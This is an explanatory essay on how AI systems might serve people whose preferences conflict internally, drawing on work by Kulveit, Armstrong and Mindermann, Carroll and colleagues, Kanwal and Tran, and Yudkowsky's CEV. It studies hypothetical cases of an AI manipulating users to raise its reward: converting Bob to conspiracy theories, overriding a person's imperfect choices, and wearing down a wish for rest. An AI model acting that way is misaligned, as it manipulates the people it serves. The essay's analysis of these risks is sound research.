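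Kulveit suggested in 2018 that many individual preferences are mostly a wish to have preferences compatible with those of the people around us, based on our mental simulations of them. If so, an AI that studies one person in isolation could mistake tastes copied from the neighbours for the person's own.

One commenter on the 2023 post, who favours taking meta-preferences into account, had made peace with "multiple fixed points", meaning that a conflict can have several stable outcomes. The commenter expected this because people can be modelled as having preferences in many ways, and thought that any process promising a unique answer must be biased somewhere. The commenter considered plenty of the fixed points good, and argued that we need to build a reasoning process that is trustworthy by our own standards, which will then lead us to a good outcome. Another commenter thought that alignment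 with meta-preferences might work "most of the way" before running into the same conceptual limits as alignment with preferences.

Kulveit answered that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people ending up in a bad place through a process they set up but don't understand. For example, he would trust a long deliberation among humans more than one among successive AI models. The commenter replied that this was fair enough.

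That exchange answers the weaker half of the objection, since having several acceptable futures is normal. Nobody thinks a student is incoherent because they could become either a happy doctor or a happy teacher. But we can't judge the process by the person's eventual approval, because in the example above the person approves of both extremes. The commenter's standard has to apply to the process itself.

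### A theory of agents made of agents

Kulveit's own hope is a theory of hierarchical agency, meaning a mathematical account of agents that consist of other agents. He counts something as an agent when a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short and useful, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse". By that test companies, states and some parts of a mind can all be agents. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets three requirements for the theory:

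- Wholes and parts must be the same type of mathematical object, so that the theory works at any scale.
- It must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain agency at the expense of their parts.
- Its objects must represent intentions, such as goals and beliefs.

He compares the present with the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all had ideas about conflict and cooperation but no common mathematics. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, come close to what he wants, but the objects in them have no goals.

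A cult shows why the second requirement is hard to meet. On AXRP, Kulveit describes its members as losing agency to the group. If asked, they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match what the cult wants. Any method that checks only whether the members' present wishes are satisfied will therefore miss the problem. A person who has suppressed their need for rest until they no longer notice it would pass the same check. Kulveit contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, whose members can do more because they belong to it. He would like the theory to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, and which ways of changing one's values are fair.

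Several readers doubted the plan. One argued that treating a human mind as a composite of agents models it "very poorly", and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The same reader noted that economics and psychology use mathematics to describe parts of their subject but seldom the whole. Another, drawing on physics, warned that the rules governing small parts often stop holding at larger scales, which would count against a theory with the same interactions at every level. On mathematics, Kulveit replied that a formal specification of how values should develop would survive increases in intelligence better than one in ordinary language, because how a model interprets a word such as "honesty" may shift under heavy training.

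The objection from neuroscience is weaker than it might seem, because the toy model allows for parts that are not agents and the conflicts in this section require only competing wishes. But if the parts are not agents, a theory of agents made of agents may be the wrong tool for studying them.

Some formal work has since appeared. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which the outcomes it favours are the more probable ones. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. To combine two agents, they multiply their probabilities after raising each to the power of a weight:

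P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ / Z,

where β₁ and β₂ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities do so too. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different distributions can't both gain when there are only two possible outcomes, because making one outcome more likely makes the other less likely. With three or more outcomes, every member of a group can gain, but not if the group averages its members' probabilities. Averaging can never make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Lee and colleagues compare it to choosing a dictator at random.

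Work and Rest can both gain if they already agree about most things, as in this invented case with equal weights:

| | Report | Sleep | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Rest | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Combined | 3.3% | 3.3% | 93.4% |

Work's and Rest's expected utilities both rise from −0.38 to −0.34. But if Work instead gives 60% to the report, 10% to sleep and 30% to the compromise, and Rest gives 10% to the report, 60% to sleep and 30% to the compromise, combining them with equal weights lowers both utilities from −0.90 to −1.33. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. A designer could use results like these to learn when a fair merger is impossible, but would still have to decide what to do for the person in that case.

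The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, since a combination of agents is again a probability distribution, and it partly meets the third. The cult is still a problem for it. If a group gradually changes a member until the member's distribution is identical to the group's, the member's expected utility is the same inside the group as outside it, so by this definition the member loses nothing by belonging. The same would be true of Rest if an assistant wore it down until it wanted only to finish the report.

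## How does the problem bear on value learning and coherent extrapolated volition?

Bargaining, voting and markets all start from parts of a person whose preferences the designer already knows. In practice, an AI has to infer what people want from what they do and say, a task researchers call value learning. Inner conflict makes this harder, and even after the AI has learned everything there is to learn, it still has to choose how to handle the conflict.

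### Inferring wants from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal version of value learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an AI learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. If a driver always takes the longer road along the coast, the AI might infer that the driver values the view.

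That inference assumes that the driver is good at getting what they want. A driwho wants to get home quickly but misjudges distances might take the same road. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could learn what a person wants and how they err at the same time. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

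Every reward function passes this test, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π anyway. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
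- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always fails.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. If (p, R) describes a person who pursues happiness with ordinary skill, then (−p, −R) describes one who pursues misery and fails in a way that produces the same behaviour. The programs for the two pairs are about equally long.

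In a poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the winning cards. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both explain the call. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could tell which one Alice has by examining the steps of her reasoning, if we knew what each step meant.

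Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd and reversed pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated, since it must record many details of human error. They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them, although treating that writing as evidence of what people want is itself a normative assumption.

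Inner conflict adds a different difficulty, because a person whose parts want different things may not have the single reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann look for. If the person with the free evening plans well, no single reward function over evenings fits all their choices, but if the AI allows for errors, any reward function can fit them. The AI could decide that the person loves work and suffers from laziness, or that the person loves rest and suffers from guilt. Either way, it would treat one part as the person and the other as a mistake.

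Suppose the AI avoids this and learns both parts and Σ exactly. It then knows every number in the table of evenings but not how much weight to give Work, and it can't learn that by watching the person for longer.

Choosing the wrong explanation could be harmful. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI maximizing a reward function can increase the reward by overriding a person who pursues it imperfectly, even if the AI only makes that person pursue it perfectly. An AI that had classed the wish for rest as an error would therefore have a reason to remove that wish, as the productivity assistant does.

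Researchers have tried to remove the effects of ignorance, bias or addiction from people's preferences before acting on them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every such correction depends on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information. In their example, a person who puts career before relationships shows the same preference whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They would rather have AI systems represent why people value things, though they describe this approach as still mostly theoretical. Knowing the person's reasons would help with the free evening if Work turned out to be only social pressure. It would help less if the person had good reasons for both working and resting.

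### Preferences that change

An AI may also have to choose between what a person wanted before, wants now and will want later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. Micah Carroll wrote in a comment on *The self-unalignment problem* that the work formalises some of the ways people are not self-aligned.

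Carroll and colleagues' model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an AI's action in one state leads to another state and earns a reward. It adds a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, so a designer has to decide which of these reward functions count when defining what the AI should do.

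In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

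Most people would call this manipulation, but the same numbers could also describe a child who hates piano practice at first and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may depend on facts missing from the model's formal structure.

They compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
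| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
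| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Favours clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight standards either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. They liken recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to the real-time standard, and the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final standard.

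The initial standard can be unsafe, even though an AI that ignores future preferences has no obvious reason to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. An AI serving that ambition would push him into a life he then dislikes, and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that is Pareto-optimal. If we treat Work and Rest as two such selves, and doing nothing means scrolling, ParetoUD picks the compromise, because it is the only one of the four evenings that both prefer to scrolling. But if months of scrolling could turn the person into someone who likes scrolling best, that possible self would veto the compromise, and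 the AI would have to leave the person scrolling.

These small invented cases prove that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would. On the other hand, the model gives the AI full knowledge of how people's preferences work, which real systems lack. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

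### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that an AI's influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. Their constructive alignment has an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They then propose five limits:

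- **Inner coherence:** the AI must not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the course of events when looking back from the end.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI must not make the factual errors behind someone's preferences worse.
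- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

The coherence limit is the one closest to the self-unalignment problem. Kanwal and Tran write it as

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where Dₜ measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t, γ is a number up to 1 that can discount later conflict, and ε is the most conflict allowed.

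An AI could meet this limit either by helping someone find a better compromise or by suppressing one side of the conflict. Suppose Work and Rest disagree by 1 every evening for 100 evenings, and γ is 1, so the total is 100. If an assistant wears down the wish for rest within ten evenings, the total is at most 10. Reflective endorsement wouldn't prevent this, because the person who looks back no longer misses the rest. Bounded influence could, but only if the designer sets a strict enough bound. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of that bound, how to measure the layers, and which baseline to use, though they warn that a baseline of no intervention works badly for cases such as addiction.

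Constructive alignment is a framework, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiment with it. They present the mathematics as a starting point for research.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an older and more ambitious proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should first act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The paper is mostly about humanity as a whole, but it also deals with conflict within one person.

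In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his decision is for A but his volition is for B. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that gets from a person's mind to their volition a "dynamic", and names three things that make its results less reliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when a person might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
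- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now.

Yudkowsky then discusses two cases in which Fred might want to kill a man called Steve. In the first, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that murdering Steve would not help Fred. In the second, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. In the extrapolation, this hope grows, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

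In the toy model's terms, CEV here overrides Σ in favour of the part that Fred endorses. The dynamic checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out his volition. This works well for Fred, who disowns his hatred, but the person with the free evening may not disown either work or rest. Yudkowsky recognises this difficulty. He writes that a person who is unsure what kind of person to become may therefore be unsure about millions of other decisions, and that extrapolating the wish to be better can increase spread as well as reduce it.

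For such cases he proposes that spread, muddle and distance should weaken an instruction to do something much more than an instruction not to do something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

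The rule is a sensible guard against drastic mistakes such as the holiday planner's, but it resembles the Σ that produced the scrolling, in which each part could block a plan more easily than carry one out. In a passage he soon added to the same text, Yudkowsky raised a related worry that applying the rule to humanity would make the AI's starting procedure too hard to replace with a better one. He moved the rule out of the core of CEV and into a list of optional features for a good society.

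If a person's or humanity's wishes are too chaotic, the AI must leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. "Humanity doesn't want anything coherent" is an acceptable result. Admitting this is honest, but a present-day assistant that gave no answer whenever its user had conflicting wishes would be of little use.

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar say that CEV "actually aims at the problem" but is far from well defined in an engineering sense, "despite claims to the contrary". Much of the self-unalignment problem, they suggest, amounts to asking what CEV means in terms of training objectives, loss functions and code. (A loss function is the number that training tries to make as small as possible.)

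Yudkowsky largely concedes this in the 2004 text. He calls spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc", says of the whole text that "It doesn't say how to do it", and accepts that some of the remaining problems may be "impossible or ill-defined". He requires the starting procedure to be well defined in an engineering sense, but leaves that to future work. The complaint about contrary claims therefore applies more to later enthusiasm for CEV than to the original proposal.

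Kulveit and Yudkowsky disagree more substantially about what happens if different starting procedures lead to different stable results. Kulveit worries that some of those results would be bad. Yudkowsky's response is "okay. Whatever", as long as each result is a good place to live. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. A judge could catch a disaster, but would decide with the same kind of divided mind that CEV is meant to improve on. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward, so someone still has to justify choosing it.

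### Can the problem wait?

If nobody can yet say how to extrapolate a divided person's values, one suggestion is to postpone the question by letting people deliberate for thousands of years, perhaps in a simulation, and having AI systems act on the result. Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea but point out that an AI would have to run the deliberation reliably, and that building such an AI already requires a lot of alignment.

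Another suggestion is to leave the problem to more capable AIs. Kulveit and Hadshar trace this approach to Yudkowsky, who focused on aligning arbitrarily powerful systems and set aside almost everything about the people they would serve. Kulveit and Hadshar expect very powerful systems to develop out of weaker ones, so how today's systems treat people whose own values conflict could affect which systems come next.

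Kulveit says he discussed a version of this many years ago with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed iterated amplification. In this method, a person works with copies of an AI assistant to answer questions too hard for the person alone. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process. By Kulveit's account, he and Christiano disagreed about self-unalignment, and this affected their views of the method. Kulveit thinks that if the method starts from a bundle of conflicting values, it could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He doesn't set out Christiano's side.

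In a February 2025 comment, Kulveit described this conversation and compared the danger to a game in which a clever philosopher leads someone, one reasonable step at a time, from their own values to the conclusion that they ought to suffer horribly. Some people would rather not play, and AIs may be much better at it than any philosopher.

One reader replied that this doesn't matter for existential risk. The reader agreed that extrapolation can lead to arbitrary values, but argued that if AIs follow instructions, people can order them not to extrapolate to conclusions that involve torturing or killing anyone. On this view, the problem counts against CEV and similar plans, but not against making AI safe to use.

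The reply is persuasive about catastrophes, since almost every part of almost every person would give that order, and Kulveit himself expects the parts to agree about avoiding a horrible death. But it depends on solving instruction-following, which Kulveit regards as roughly alignment with the output of Σ, and it gives no guidance in milder cases. For example, Alice has given her assistant two clear instructions about food, neither of them about torture, and the assistant can't follow both.

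In the same comment, Kulveit said that there was still no good answer, and that he didn't trust either assuming the problem away or delegating it to future systems. But he had become a little more hopeful, because existing AIs already seemed to do a lot of value extrapolation, with results that sometimes seemed "surprisingly sane". He wrote that people might get lucky, or that more of morality might converge than he had thought. He added that AI companies don't necessarily want to build AIs that extrapolate values in this way.

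This was an impression rather than a measurement, and the models of early 2025 are now far behind the best ones. Sensible answers to single questions are also weak evidence about amplification, where each round of extrapolation starts from the previous result, so small distortions could build up.
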